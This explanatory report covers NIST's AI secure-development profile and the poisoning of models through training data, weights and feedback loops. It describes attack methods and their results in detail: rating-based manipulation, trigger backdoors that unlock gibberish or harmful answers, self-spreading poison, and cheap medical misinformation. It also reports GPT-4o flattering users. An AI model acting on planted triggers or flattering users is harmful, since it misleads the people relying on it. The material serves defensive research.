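# Secure software development for generative AI and dual-use foundation models: protecting training data and configuration parameters

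## How a model is built from data and parameters

Secure software development is the branch of computer security that deals with how people build programs rather than how they defend them once running. It traditionally protects source code, the outside libraries that the code relies on, and the machines that turn both into a finished product. Developers of large AI models must also protect two things that ordinary programs lack: a huge body of training data, much of it produced by people they don't know, and the weights, a file of billions of numbers that a training run computes from the data and that determines how the model behaves. Anyone who can alter the data or the weights can alter the model without changing its code.

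*Secure Software Development Practices for Generative AI and Dual-Use Foundation Models* (Booth, Souppaya and colleagues, 2024) extends the Secure Software Development Framework (SSDF), a US government set of practices for building any kind of software, to the development of AI models. The National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), the federal agency for technical standards, published it in July 2024 as SP 800-218A (the AI profile), under an executive order that President Trump revoked the following January. The profile is for organisations that develop their own generative AI or dual-use foundation models, build software on such models, or acquire the resulting products. It uses the order's definition of a dual-use foundation model, which is a model that has at least tens of billions of parameters, was trained on broad data, generally without human labels, and can be used in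 many contexts. The model must also perform very well, or be easily modified to do so, at tasks that seriously threaten security, the economy, or public health and safety. Examples include helping non-experts make weapons of mass destruction, automating cyberattacks, and evading human control by deception. A model that meets this definition is still covered if it has safeguards against misuse. The profile covers sourcing data, designing, training, fine-tuning and evaluating models, and building them into other software. It leaves out deployment and operation, along with most of data governance beyond the security of the data that developers use.

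The profile applies to a seven-billion-parameter model that designs proteins. The model is too small to be a dual-use foundation model, however dangerous its output, but it is generative AI because it generates content. A small spam filter is not covered because it is neither generative AI nor a dual-use foundation model. The profile also doesn't cover running a public chatbot, which counts as operation, but it does cover the chat logs once a developer selects them as training data.

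### From raw text to a released model

*Adversarial Machine Learning* (Vassilev, Oprea and colleagues, 2025), NIST's taxonomy of attacks on AI systems, illustrates the training process with InstructGPT, a language model that OpenAI presented in 2022. Current pipelines are more elaborate but have the same main stages.

The first step in building a model is collecting data. Models improve with more data, and Vassilev and colleagues cite an estimate that training a 520-billion-parameter model efficiently may take 11 trillion tokens (a token is a word or a fragment of one). Nobody can commission that much text, so developers scrape the web, starting from a list of addresses and saving the raw pages in an archive. Some dataset publishers distribute only the list, and each user then downloads the pages again.

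Filtering programs use either fixed rules or the scores of a small classifier model to remove duplicates, spam and other unwanted text from the archive, and write the cleaned text to files. A tokenizer, a file that pairs fragments of text with numbers, then converts the cleaned text into long sequences of numbers.

Pretraining reads those sequences, along with an architecture file (how many layers the model has, and how wide they are) and a file of training settings. The weights start out random. The training program has the model predict the next token, measures the error, and shifts the weights slightly in the direction that would have reduced it:

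new weights = old weights − learning rate × gradient of the error

The learning rate, one of the training settings, scales each update to the model's weights. The gradient used in an update depends on the examples the program has just processed, so each batch of text affects the weights. The program periodically saves a copy of the weights, called a checkpoint. At two bytes per weight, a checkpoint of a 70-billion-parameter model takes up 140 gigabytes. The final checkpoint is the base model, which continues text fluently but does not reliably follow instructions.

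Supervised fine-tuning repeats the training procedure on a much smaller dataset of high-quality examples. For InstructGPT, these were ideal responses from an assistant. The process reads the base model's weights and writes new ones.

Training on preferences then takes two steps. People compare pairs of answers, and the developer trains a reward model on the file of comparisons, so that it gives the better answer a higher score. A common formula puts the probability that people prefer answer A to answer B at 1 / (1 + e^(b − a)), where a and b are the two scores. In the second step, reinforcement learning, the main model answers a file of prompts, the reward model scores the answers, and the training program adjusts the main model's weights to make high-scoring answers likelier. The reward model itself stays with the developer. Its errors do not, because the main model's weights move towards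 whatever it scores highly. (Developers now also take rewards from automatic checks, for instance whether a program passes its tests.)

Evaluation runs the candidate weights on test files and produces scores and reports. Booth and colleagues call the inputs to these stages "training, testing, fine-tuning, and aligning data". "Aligning data" most naturally means the comparisons and prompts used in preference training, though their glossary doesn't define it.

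At release, the developer either publishes the weights, along with the architecture file, tokenizer and prompt template needed to use them, or keeps the files and offers access to the model over the internet. Other firms often fine-tune published weights, sometimes by training an adaptation layer, a small add-on file that modifies the original. Vassilev and colleagues note that different organisations often collect the data, train the model and build the application. A file can therefore pass through several organisations before anyone uses it.

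### Why a trained model blurs code and data

Ordinary software keeps instructions and data apart. A programmer writes the code, a colleague reviews it, and the finished program treats whatever users type only as data to store or calculate with. Serious bugs arise when this separation fails. In SQL injection, a decades-old attack on databases, the attacker types a database command into a form field meant for something like a surname, and a carelessly written program executes it. The well-known fix is to send the command and the user's text to the database through separate channels.

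A language model receives the developer's instructions and the document it is supposed to summarise as one stream of text, so a command hidden in the document can take effect. Vassilev and colleagues trace many of the weaknesses of language-model applications to this lack of separate channels.

Programmers write the instructions for a conventional program, but a model's weights come from training. The code that runs the model is mostly multiplication and addition, and it is identical for a sound model and a sabotaged one. In that sense, the training data are like source code, and the training run is like the compiler that turns source code into a working program.

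Model weights are harder to review than source code. A reviewer can compare two versions of a source file and see which lines changed, but one more training step changes almost every weight slightly, and no single weight corresponds to a behaviour that the reviewer could approve or reject. Rebuilding the model from its data is also a poor check, because it is very expensive and two runs on the same data often produce slightly different weights (parallel processors add numbers in varying order). Booth and colleagues consider the usual versioning and reproducibility practices suitable for the code that defines a model's architecture, but they say the weights are hard to track because they exist only after training. They ask organisations to document whichever parts their secure practices do not cover.

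### What counts as a configuration parameter

Booth and colleagues never define "configuration parameter", and they use the term in two ways. In their introduction, they give model weights as an example of configuration parameters. But they list the two separately in their recommendations on monitoring and in task PS.1.3, one of the profile's numbered actions, under which organisations should protect "all model weights and configuration parameter data". The glossary does define "model weight", as a number inside the model that helps determine its outputs.

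The wide sense, with weights included, is more useful, because it picks out everything besides code and data that an attacker could alter to change the model. Two lines of shorthand make it exact:

weights = Train(data, settings)

output = Run(weights, run-time configuration, input)

Configuration parameters are the weights, the settings and the run-time configuration. The training program or the finished model processes data and input, so these are not configuration parameters. On this reading, PS.1.3 lists the most valuable item first.

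| Item | What it fixes | Configuration parameter? |
|---|---|---|
| Weights | Nearly all of the model's behaviour | Yes |
| Training settings, such as the learning rate or the share of each data source | How training turns data into weights | Yes |
| Tokenizer | How text becomes numbers, in training and in use | Yes |
| Prompt template | The markers and standing text around a user's message | Yes if it ships with the model; otherwise unclear |
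| Adaptation layer | Changes to an existing model's behaviour | Yes, as a small set of weights |
| Reward model | Which answers training reinforces | Unclear |
| Training examples and comparisons | What the model learns from | No |

The reward model is hard to classify. It works like a setting for the main model, since it steers training and is not used afterward, but it is also a complete model with its own weights. Booth and colleagues name it separately and advise storing it apart from both AI models and data. The classification makes little practical difference because PS.1.3 covers "all model weights", including those of a reward model.

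Prompt templates are harder to classify. A template that the developer publishes with the weights is clearly configuration. A system prompt, the standing instructions that an application's designer puts before every conversation, determines behaviour in the same way, and writing one while building the application falls within the profile's scope. If an operator edits it a year later in a live service, that counts as operation, which the profile does not cover, although the effect on the model's output may be identical.

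The looseness of the term can leave parts of a model unprotected. Booth and colleagues mention neither tokenizers nor prompt templates, so a company could lock its weights away, leave the tokenizer in a shared folder that every employee can edit, and believe it had carried out PS.1.3.

### Poisoning, backdoors and their neighbours

Vassilev and colleagues classify attacks partly by what the attacker controls. In data poisoning, the attacker controls part of the training data and inserts or modifies samples, which then corrupt the model during an otherwise normal training run. In model poisoning, the attacker controls the model's parameters and doesn't need to alter the data.

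The glossary defines model poisoning more loosely, as modifying the training process itself. This definition covers an attacker who changes the learning rate or swaps the reward model. Such an attack fits better under model poisoning than data poisoning because it leaves the training data unchanged.

Whether an attack is called data poisoning or model poisoning sometimes depends on whether one takes the supplier's view or the user's. Suppose a supplier trains a model on poisoned data and posts the weights for others to download. The supplier used data poisoning, but a company that downloads the weights never sees the data and cannot filter it. For the company, this is model poisoning, which is how Vassilev and colleagues classify maliciously designed pre-trained models.

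An attacker can create a backdoor by tampering with either the training data or the parameters. The model then behaves normally until its input contains a trigger, which makes it do what the attacker chose. In one example from image recognition, a small square of white pixels makes the model give whatever label the attacker wants. The trigger has to be rare in ordinary use, or users would stumble on it. The attacker must plant the backdoor and later get the trigger into an input. Targeted poisoning makes the model go wrong on a few particular inputs without an added trigger, while some other poisoning degrades the model until it is useless.

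In a prompt injection attack, the attacker supplies text that overrides the application's instructions, either by typing it in directly or by planting it in a web page or document that the system later retrieves. The attack does not change the training data or the weights, so removing the text ends it. However, if a developer trains on the conversation, the same text can poison the model.

Unlike poisoning, which breaches a model's integrity, theft of its weights breaches confidentiality and leaves the owner's copy working as before. A thief may copy the file, a conventional break-in that Vassilev and colleagues leave to other taxonomies. A thief may also send the model carefully designed queries and infer weights from the answers, which Vassilev and colleagues call model extraction. Research they cite used this method to recover only one layer of commercial language models. Stolen weights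 can also help prepare other attacks, because whoever holds them can search at leisure for inputs that defeat the model's safeguards.

When a model's weights are published, a user can download them and train away the model's refusals without stealing anything or altering anyone else's copy. Vassilev and colleagues call this fine-tuning circumvention.

NIST is revising the taxonomy, but the 2025 edition remains the final text for now. NIST (2026) released a draft on 9 November, with comments open until 18 December. The draft concentrates on attacks on AI agents, systems that use software tools to carry out tasks by themselves, and adds a separate index for them. It keeps the arrangement by life-cycle stage and by the attacker's goals, capabilities and knowledge. It also uses "SI", for "super intelligence", where earlier editions used "AI", because an executive order of 29 September required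 the change in federal documents. The new term covers the same technologies, according to MeriTalk's *Trump Orders Agencies to Replace ‘AI’ With ‘Super Intelligence’*.

### Hashes and signatures

To show that a dataset or weights file is unchanged, developers use cryptographic tools such as hashes. A hash is a short string, often 256 bits long, that a public function computes from a file of any size. Changing a single bit of the file produces a very different string, and the function is designed to make it infeasible to construct a second file with the same hash. Anyone with a trustworthy copy of the original hash can therefore check a file by recomputing its hash and comparing the two.

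A digital signature adds evidence of who vouched for the file. The signer uses a secret key to compute the signature from the file's hash, and anyone with the matching public key can check that the holder of the secret key signed exactly that file. An attacker who breaks into a download server can replace both a file and the hash listed beside it, but cannot sign the replacement without the secret key.

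Hashes and signatures detect only changes made after someone computed the hash or signed the file. If the dataset was already poisoned by then, it will pass every later check.

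## How training data and parameters form a loop that can be manipulated

Bad data can enter a dataset before anyone hashes it, and some of it may come from an earlier version of the same model. Booth and colleagues raise this risk in one sentence of their introduction, writing that models, their configuration parameters and the data they interact with, including users' queries, can form closed loops "that can be manipulated for unintended functionality". They don't explain how such a loop arises or give an example, and none of the profile's tasks mentions loops.

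### How the loop closes

A model's parameters shape its outputs. Some of those outputs, or people's reactions to them, go into the data for the next round of training, and that data sets the next parameters. In shorthand:

next data = Collect(outputs, outside material)

next weights = Train(next data, settings)

When developers train on a model's outputs, the weights that produced those outputs help determine the new weights. Conventional programs rarely work like this. For example, developers don't use the payslips from a payroll program to build its next version.

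A loop forms when the developer's own programs collect what users type and click and carry it into training. An attacker can then influence the weights by using the product, without direct access to the training data or the weights file. Booth and colleagues recommend keeping weights and configuration parameters separate from training data. This makes it harder for an intruder in one store to alter the other, but the loop remains because the programs that connect the two stores have permission to do so.

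Loops can also improve a model. For example, when users rate wrong answers down and the developer trains on those ratings, mistakes should become rarer with each round. The danger of a loop depends on how many new bad examples each bad example leads to.

### When bad examples multiply

The following illustration is the author's own, with invented numbers. A developer retrains a model in rounds, and four quantities describe the data:

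- b is the share of bad examples in one round's training data (a small number)
- a is the share that an attacker freshly adds each round
- r is the number of bad examples that each one breeds in the next round, by way of the model's outputs
- g is the share of bad examples that filtering removes before training

The share in the next round is then

b(next) = (1 − g)(r b + a)

Suppose r is 1.5. If the filter catches 20% of bad examples, the inherited part grows by a factor of 0.8 × 1.5 = 1.2 each round and keeps growing even if the attacker stops after the first round. If the filter catches 40%, the factor is 0.9, and the bad share levels off at 6a, the solution to b = 0.9b + 0.6a. Without the loop, the same filter would hold the share at 0.6a, so the loop makes the attacker ten times as effective even though the filter keeps the bad share bounded.

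| Bad share, starting from clean data | After 1 round | After 5 | After 10 | Long run |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Loop, filter catches 20% | 0.8a | 6.0a | 20.8a | Keeps growing |
| Loop, filter catches 40% | 0.6a | 2.5a | 3.9a | 6a |
| No loop, filter catches 40% | 0.6a | 0.6a | 0.6a | 0.6a |

The threshold is g = 1 − 1/r, or one third when r is 1.5. Epidemiologists use the same formula to calculate the share of a population that must be immune to stop a disease from spreading, where r is the number of people each patient infects. Near the threshold, a slightly better filter makes a large difference.

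The formula holds only while b is small, since no dataset can be more than 100% bad. It treats r and g as fixed, although attackers change tactics and developers react when a problem grows. It assumes that the filter catches inherited and fresh examples equally well, and that each round's data replaces the last, whereas many developers keep old data and start from old weights. It also doesn't measure how much harm a given share does. A small number of poisoned documents can corrupt a single training run, so a share that has levelled off may still be too high.

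### Ratings from users

In March 2016, Microsoft released Tay, a Twitter chatbot designed to learn from conversation. Users sent it racist and abusive messages, it posted similar ones, and Microsoft withdrew it within a day. Tay was an early case of users corrupting a chatbot, but it is weaker evidence for the loop than its reputation suggests. Users got some of the worst posts by telling the bot to repeat their words, which requires no learning, and it is unclear how many of the others came from changed parameters.

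Chat services now commonly collect user ratings, and developers later train on them in batches. *LLM Hypnosis* (Hillel, Bhagwat and colleagues, 2025) presents an attack that needs only prompts and a rating button. There were reasons to think training on ratings was safe, since users can't write the answers they rate and honest ratings should outweigh a few dishonest ones.

The attacker asks the model to flip a coin and reply with a false statement on heads and a true one on tails. In one version, the false statement was that a "wag" is an animal from the African jungle that likes apples (no such animal exists). The attacker gives false replies a thumbs-up and true ones a thumbs-down. The coin flip gets the model to produce both, which matters because ratings only shift the odds among answers the model already gives. If the model never gave the false reply, the attacker would have nothing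 to reward, and if it always did, the ratings would have little left to change.

Hillel and colleagues simulated the resulting logs with 2,000 rated examples, 10% of them from the attacker and the rest from a public collection of ordinary feedback. They trained Zephyr-7B-beta, an open model with seven billion parameters, on them. Before the attack, the model chose the false answer to a two-option question about wags 5% of the time. Afterwards it did so 51% of the time, or 65% if the attacker had added "What is a Wag?" to the coin-flip prompt. The model's score on a test of general knowledge and reasoning stayed around 60%, so a developer who watched only such scores would not have noticed the attack.

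Honest ratings did little to weaken the attack, and the number of poisoned examples mattered more than their share of the total. In a test with fake financial news, 100 poisoned examples among 10,000 ordinary ones led the model to choose the false answer 73% of the time, compared with 34% without them.

The attack was much weaker when the model had to answer in its own words. When asked open-ended questions about wags or the stock market, it reverted to its original answers in every run with up to 5,000 examples, even when 40% were poisoned. After training on 10,000 examples, half of them poisoned, it gave false answers only 16% of the time. Insecure code was easier to induce. With 200 poisoned examples out of 2,000, the model disabled a security check on web connections in 60% of its open-ended solutions. Hillel and colleagues suggest that shifting a model between existing behaviors is easier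 than overriding facts it has learned. The attack was also much less effective under DPO, another common method of training on preferences, for which they report figures of 11% for multiple choice and 5% for open answers.

The experiment shows that users can change a model's parameters through the model's own outputs, but it covered only one round of training and didn't test whether the change grows in later rounds.

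The same process had already caused a deployed model to misbehave without an attacker. In April 2025, OpenAI updated GPT-4o, a model behind ChatGPT, and the new version flattered users, validated their doubts and encouraged impulsive actions. OpenAI's first statement, *Sycophancy in GPT‑4o*, attributed the problem to too much focus on short-term feedback. OpenAI's *Expanding on what we missed with sycophancy* (2025) added that the update had introduced a reward based on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings. Users sometimes prefer agreeable answers, and the new reward, together with other changes, weakened the main reward signal that had been limiting flattery. OpenAI called this an early assessment, and the update also changed how the model used memory and newer data, so the ratings may not have been the only cause. OpenAI withdrew the update within days, before ratings of the flattering version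 could be used to train a successor.

### Reward models

A corrupted judgement can have a wider effect once a developer trains a reward model on it, because the model applies what it learned to every answer it scores. In 2023, Rando and Tramèr used poisoned human feedback to plant a backdoor that unlocks harmful answers. Hillel and colleagues class this as an attack that assumes privileged access to the training pipeline, which ordinary users don't have.

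A reward can also go wrong by accident and affect several generations of models, as OpenAI's *Where the goblins came from* (2026) describes. After OpenAI launched GPT-5.1 in November 2025, use of the word "goblin" in ChatGPT rose by 175%, and it rose further with later models. OpenAI traced the habit to a reward meant to encourage an optional "Nerdy" personality. In 76.2% of the datasets it audited, that reward tended to score answers with "goblin" or "gremlin" higher than answers to the same problem without them. The Nerdy personality produced 2.5% of ChatGPT's responses but 66.7% of the mentions of goblins. But during training, mentions rose by nearly the same proportion in answers written without the Nerdy prompt as in answers written with it.

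OpenAI explains the habit as a loop. The reward favours playful answers, some of which contain creature words, so these words become more common in the answers the model writes during training. OpenAI then uses some of those answers as examples for supervised fine-tuning, which strengthens the habit. A search of the fine-tuning data for GPT-5.5 found many mentions of goblins and gremlins, and further investigation added raccoons, trolls, ogres and pigeons to the list. This is good evidence that model-written answers carried the habit into new training data. OpenAI reported no comparison with a model trained without those examples, so it is unclear how much reusing the answers added to the effect of the reward.

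The goblins were easy to search for, but the LessWrong essay *the goblins are the paperclips* argues that most errors of this kind won't be limited to a single noun. A model may start using its tools more often, or become worse at judging how confident it should be. An attacker could try to cause such a change.

A model can serve as its own reward model. In *Self-reward can elicit diverse model personas*, Zhong (2026) had Qwen3.5-2B, a small chat model, reward each of its own answers from 0 to 9 without any criteria, and trained it on those rewards for 600 steps. All 60 runs started from the same model and used the same prompts in the same order, though half worded the reward request differently. The resulting models differed widely. Some claimed human-like feelings, one wrote like a Party loyalist, and one wrote that its own answer deserved full marks. Zhong calls this a toy project and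 cautions, among other caveats, that many of the trained models say yes to almost any question. Still, the spread suggests that small chance differences can grow when nothing outside the loop corrects them.

### Training data that models write

Developers use model-written examples at almost every stage of training. In *Virus Infection Attack on LLMs*, Liang, Ye and colleagues (2025) tested whether poison in a model's training data carries over into the text it writes. They poisoned 2% of the fine-tuning data for an eight-billion-parameter Llama 3 model, then counted how many of its answers to ordinary questions contained the poisoned content. With standard attacks, usually fewer than one in 200 did.

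Standard poison rarely spreads because it affects only a narrow range of inputs. If an attacker has corrupted a model's answers about one politician, the poison won't show up when the next developer asks the model about algebra. In the public question sets that Liang and colleagues examined, fewer than one question in 400 concerned a poisoned subject. Adding more poison doesn't help, because the attacker can't control which questions the next developer asks.

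Liang and colleagues then designed an attack that does spread. The attacker inserts the message into ordinary answers, at common phrases that many different continuations can follow. One training example is an itinerary for a virtual tour of Africa that includes a stray sentence about a politician. The model learns to insert the message into answers on any subject. In the most infectious version, between 62% and 88% of the model's answers contained it, depending on the message. They also tracked the new attack and standard ones through five generations of models, each trained on the previous one's output. The standard attacks faded after the first generation, while the new attack held steady or grew stronger.

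These figures allow a rough estimate of r (the calculation is this report's own). If 2% of one round's data leads to 0.1% of the next round's, each bad example leads to 0.05 others in the next round, and the poisoning dies out without filtering. If 2% leads to 86%, r is about 43, and a filter would have to catch almost 98% of the bad examples to stop the spread. That applies to a developer who trains only on the model's output. If such output makes up 5% of the data, r falls to about 2, and catching a little over half of the bad examples is enough. A developer can therefore slow the loop by using less model-written text.

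Catching even half of these examples may be hard. Liang and colleagues built a detector that looks for sudden changes in how predictable a text is. It caught 87% of the examples with a message inserted at a random point, but also wrongly flagged about 14% of clean ones. When they chose the insertion points carefully and had a language model write linking sentences around the message, the detector caught only about 30%. But this disguise also makes the message less infectious. For the message about the politician, the share of infected answers fell to 23%. Some infected answers also contradict the message, for example by stating that the mathematical constant e is 3.14 and then adding that this is really the value of pi.

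A model may pass some traits to another model through data that contains no visible sign of them. In *Subliminal Learning* (2025), Cloud and colleagues instructed a "teacher" model to love cats and had it continue lists of random numbers. They deleted anything that wasn't a number and trained a "student" model on the rest. When asked for its favourite animal, the student named cats more often than before. A content filter would find nothing to remove from this data, so g would be close to zero.

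The effect now looks more fragile than it first did. In *Subliminal Learning is a LoRA Artifact*, Nief, Fu and colleagues (2026) repeated the experiment with more animals and training settings. LoRA is a common method that trains an added layer and leaves the original weights unchanged. A setting called the rank determines the layer's size. The trait passed on most strongly at intermediate ranks and did not pass on when they trained all the weights. The effect also depended on the surrounding text. At rank 32, a student trained with Qwen's standard system prompt mentioned wolves in 50.4% of its answers about animals when that prompt was present and 12.9% when it was absent, compared with 8.9% before training.

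Developers can't dismiss the risk yet. Cloud and colleagues also found the effect in GPT-4o and GPT-4.1 models fine-tuned through OpenAI's service. OpenAI doesn't publish how that service trains models, so Nief and colleagues could explain the effect only in open models. LoRA is popular because it takes little compute, and a company that trains and runs its assistant under the same system prompt provides the matching text that the effect needs.

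### Filters, labels and the open web

Developers also use models to choose or label the data for later models. For example, a classifier may score web pages for quality, or a language model may mark answers as safe or unsafe. If developers train the filter on data that earlier filters let through, g is no longer fixed. A filter trained on slightly poisoned data catches less of the poison, so the next filter is trained on more heavily poisoned data. In the illustration with r = 1.5, if the share of poison the filter catches drops from 40% to 30%, it falls below the one-third threshold, and the poisoning grows instead of staying bounded.

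Security tools had this weakness long before chatbots. Vassilev and colleagues, in their taxonomy for NIST (2025), trace the first known poisoning attack to 2006, against software that generated signatures for recognising computer worms. They also describe detectors that monitor industrial plants for cyberattacks, which operators often retrain on recent sensor readings because normal readings shift over time. During retraining, an attacker can imitate the signals of corrupted sensors, so the detector learns to accept them and later misses the real attack. If the operators leave out readings that set off an alarm, a loop forms because the detector's own alarms determine which data it is trained on next.

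The longest route runs through the open web. People publish text that models wrote, developers scrape it, and the next models train on it. The text may come from another company's model, so a loop can pass through several developers without any of them seeing all of it. Because model-written text mixes with everything else online, r is probably low here, and the results of Liang and colleagues suggest that ordinary poison would fade. But filtering is harder because a scraped page rarely comes with a record of which model, if any, wrote it.

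### Manipulation, collapse and drift

Loops can spoil a model without an attacker, and the remedies differ.

Manipulation means that someone chooses inputs in order to push the model towards behaviour that they want. The coin-flip attack is an example.

Model collapse is the loss of variety that occurs when successive models train on the output of earlier ones. Suppose a fact appears in one of every thousand documents, and a model trained on them mentions it equally often. If the next model trains on a thousand documents written by the first, the chance that none of them contains the fact is 0.999 to the power of 1,000, or about 37%. Once the fact is gone, further training on model-written text will not restore it. Rare knowledge disappears first, and the most typical answers take up a growing share of the data.

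Drift, as meant here, is a gradual change in a model's behaviour that nobody steers, usually towards whatever a reward or filter happens to favour. GPT-4o's flattery and the goblins both fit. (Engineers also speak of drift when the world changes and old data no longer match it, as with the sensor readings.)

| | Does anyone steer it? | What happens to the model | Main remedy |
|---|---|---|---|
| Manipulation | Yes | It acquires behaviour that the attacker chose | Find and remove the attacker's examples |
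| Model collapse | No | It loses rare knowledge and variety | Keep adding data that people wrote |
| Drift | No | It moves towards what the reward or filter favours | Correct the reward or filter |

The formula for *b* covers manipulation, and also drift if *a* stands for whatever the faulty reward adds. It doesn't cover model collapse, which is a loss of good examples and can happen even when *b* is zero.

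It can be hard to tell manipulation from drift by looking at the model. If a group of users had agreed to reward flattery, GPT-4o might have ended up much as it did. Rating logs would be more useful because they could show whether a few accounts or near-identical prompts supplied most of the ratings. An attacker may also push the model in a direction the loop already tends to move it, which should take fewer examples than pushing it the other way.

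### Two hard cases

If a developer trains a model once on a fixed corpus and never updates it, the data and parameters don't form a closed loop. The corpus existed before the weights, so the weights can't have influenced it. An attacker may still have poisoned the corpus, but the model won't produce new bad examples for its own training. This holds only if all of the training uses fixed examples. Reinforcement learning creates a loop within a single training run, even if the developer freezes the list of prompts, because the model writes the answers and each update changes the answers that produce the next one. A frozen corpus may also contain text from the developer's earlier models, which makes the new model part of a loop that runs through the whole series, even though it never trains on its own output.

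An assistant that stores notes about its user raises a different difficulty, because its weights never change. It writes a note after one conversation, reads the note in the next, answers accordingly and writes another. This is a closed loop only if the notes count as parameters. They work much like a system prompt, and if they count as run-time configuration, the model's outputs are setting its own parameters. Booth and colleagues' sentence is broad enough to include this, since it mentions both configuration parameters and user queries, although the profile doesn't cover operating such an assistant. The damage is easier to contain. A bad note usually affects one user, and deleting it ends the problem, unless the developer has meanwhile trained on the conversations. OpenAI reported that memory made GPT-4o's flattery worse in some cases but had no evidence that it did so broadly.

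### Does reviewing each batch break the loop?

Developers of large models can interrupt this loop because they don't let the models learn live from the public, as Microsoft intended Tay to do. They collect data, filter it, train a candidate, test it and release it only if they are satisfied. A developer who throws out a suspicious batch breaks the loop for that round. Reviews also give staff time to notice a problem. At a growth factor of 1.2, the bad share takes about four rounds to double. OpenAI made five major updates to GPT-4o in its first year, and at that rate staff would have about nine months before the share doubled.

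The objection is right about speed, but a review stops only the problems it checks for. The flattering version of GPT-4o had passed a review before release. It did well on OpenAI's automated tests, and the small group of users who tried it liked it, but no test in the release process measured flattery. Some expert testers thought the model felt slightly off, and OpenAI released it anyway, a decision it later called wrong. The user trial was also a poor safeguard because it relied partly on thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings, the same kind of signal that the update had added to training, and a model trained to win approval will tend to get good ratings.

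Working in batches helped OpenAI recover. It finished releasing the update on a Friday, saw by Sunday that something was wrong, and changed the system prompt that night. On Monday it began restoring the previous version, which took about a day. Restoring the old weights did not remove the ratings users had given the flattering version, and a developer who kept those ratings for the next round of training would bring part of the problem back.

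Deliberate poisoning is harder for reviewers to catch. In the fake-news experiment by Hillel and colleagues, about 1% of the examples were poisoned, so a reviewer who read 50 at random would have had roughly a 40% chance of seeing at least one. A search for repeated wording would do better, since a hundred requests to flip a coin stand out. But the attack worked at least as well when Hillel and colleagues varied the wording.

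Reviews can also come too late, because developers start on the next model before they have understood the last one. OpenAI removed the reward that had led its models to mention goblins and filtered creature words out of its training data, but GPT-5.5 was already in training. When employees tried that model in Codex, OpenAI's programming tool, it also mentioned goblins, so OpenAI added an instruction to suppress them.

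## How little corrupted training data is enough

A single training run on poisoned data can corrupt a model, so an attacker doesn't need a loop. The amount of poison required can be measured as a share of the training data or as a number of documents. If success depends on the share, a dataset ten times larger requires ten times as many poisoned documents, and the biggest models are the hardest to attack. If it depends on the number, the attacker needs no more poisoned documents as datasets grow, and has more places to plant them.

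How much corrupted data is enough also depends on what behaviour the attacker wants and how often it has to appear. A backdoor that works once in a hundred attempts could be enough for breaking into computers, since a popular agent runs on many machines, but it would be useless for embarrassing a chatbot's maker in a live demonstration. Researchers choose their own standards of success, so figures from different experiments are rarely directly comparable.

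### The 250-document experiment

Researchers used to describe attacks on pretraining by the share of the training data they corrupted. In *Persistent Pre-Training Poisoning of LLMs*, Zhang, Rando and colleagues (2024) poisoned 0.1% of their data. For a model trained on 260 billion tokens, that is 260 million tokens, a large amount of text for an attacker to insert into someone else's dataset.

*Poisoning Attacks on LLMs Require a Near-constant Number of Poison Samples* (Souly, Rando and colleagues, 2025) tested whether a fixed number of poisoned documents, rather than a fixed share of the training data, is enough. Most of the team worked at Anthropic (the developer of the Claude models), the UK government's AI Security Institute or the Alan Turing Institute (Britain's national institute for data science and AI). They trained models with 600 million, 2 billion, 7 billion and 13 billion parameters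 from scratch on about 20 tokens per parameter, the ratio that Hoffmann and colleagues recommended in 2022 as the best use of a fixed computing budget. They also trained the two smaller sizes on half and double that amount. They placed 100, 250 or 500 poisoned documents at random in the data and ran every combination three times, for a total of 72 models.

Each poisoned document opened with a snippet of ordinary text, followed by the trigger (the word "SUDO" in angle brackets) and several hundred random tokens. Souly and colleagues wanted to create a backdoor that makes the model write gibberish after the trigger. They measured the effect using perplexity, a measure of how unpredictable a text is, which is low for normal prose and very high for gibberish. They counted the attack as a success if perplexity rose by more than 50 after the trigger. It rose by more than 200 at every model size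 with 250 poisoned documents, but the attack failed with 100.

The poisoned documents averaged 1,680 tokens, so 250 of them contained 420,000.

| Model | Training data | Share taken up by 250 documents |
|---|---|---|
| 600 million parameters | 12 billion tokens | 0.0035%, or one token in 29,000 |
| 13 billion parameters | 260 billion tokens | 0.00016%, or one token in 620,000 |

The attack remained equally effective when the poisoned share of the training data fell by a factor of about 22. The backdoor also appeared after a similar number of poisoned documents in each model, regardless of how much clean text the model was trained on between them.

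One reason may be that larger models learn more from each example, which offsets the dilution by clean data. Another is probably that clean documents hardly ever contain the trigger, so training on them does little to undo the model's learned response to it.

Souly and colleagues checked the result with a different behaviour. They took a half-trained copy of Pythia, an open model with 6.9 billion parameters, and taught it to switch from English to German after a trigger. They varied the poisoned share from 0.1% to 5%, and success again depended on the number of poisoned examples the model was trained on. Putting many in the same batch made each one less effective. Souly and colleagues suspect that a model needs a certain number of separate weight updates that include poison to learn the behaviour, however much poison each contains.

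### Small numbers in fine-tuning

The same pattern held in fine-tuning, where the datasets are smaller and the behaviour was more harmful. Souly and colleagues fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B Instruct, an open chat model, to refuse dangerous requests unless a trigger followed them. They raised the total number of examples from 1,000 to 100,000 and the number of poisoned examples needed hardly changed. A formula fitted to the results makes this concrete:

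success rate = 0.86 × n^(−0.86^k)

Here n is the total number of examples and k is the number of poisoned ones. By this formula, a 50% success rate takes about 17 poisoned examples among 1,000 and about 20 among 100,000. Souly and colleagues warn that many other formulas would fit the same range, so this one is unreliable for much larger datasets.

They also fine-tuned GPT-3.5 Turbo through OpenAI's public service. They needed 50 to 90 poisoned examples to make it switch to German more than 80% of the time, whether the dataset held 1,000, 10,000 or 100,000 examples. But the number depended heavily on the learning rate. At the lowest rate they tried, it took 90 examples, and at 16 times that rate, it took 20. The count is therefore constant only while the training settings stay the same, and an attacker usually doesn't know them.

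### False medical claims

In a 2025 *Nature Medicine* study, Alber and colleagues tested poison that reads like ordinary text, unlike gibberish, which is easy to notice and does limited harm. They generated false medical articles with AI and put them into The Pile, a public training dataset that includes medical research. Futurism's *Poison the AI Well* reports that the researchers replaced one million of 100 billion tokens, or 0.001%, with misinformation about vaccines. This took 2,000 articles, cost about $5 and raised the amount of harmful content in the model's output by 4.8%. TechSpot reports that at the same level of poison, over 7% of the model's answers contained false information.

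These models had no trigger, so anyone who asked a medical question could get a bad answer. The review *Challenges of Implementing LLMs in Clinical Practice* notes that their scores on standard language benchmarks did not change, so the benchmarks did not reveal the poisoning. NYU Langone, the New York hospital system behind the research, reports that checking answers against a database of medical facts caught 91.9% of the harmful output.

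Alber and colleagues estimated that a similar attack on the 70-billion-parameter Llama 2, trained on two trillion tokens, would take 40,000 articles and cost less than $100. This assumes that the attacker must corrupt the same share of the training data as in their original result. If success depends on the number of corrupted documents instead, 2,000 articles costing $5 would still be enough. The attack is cheap either way, but planting 40,000 articles where a developer will collect them is much harder than planting 2,000.

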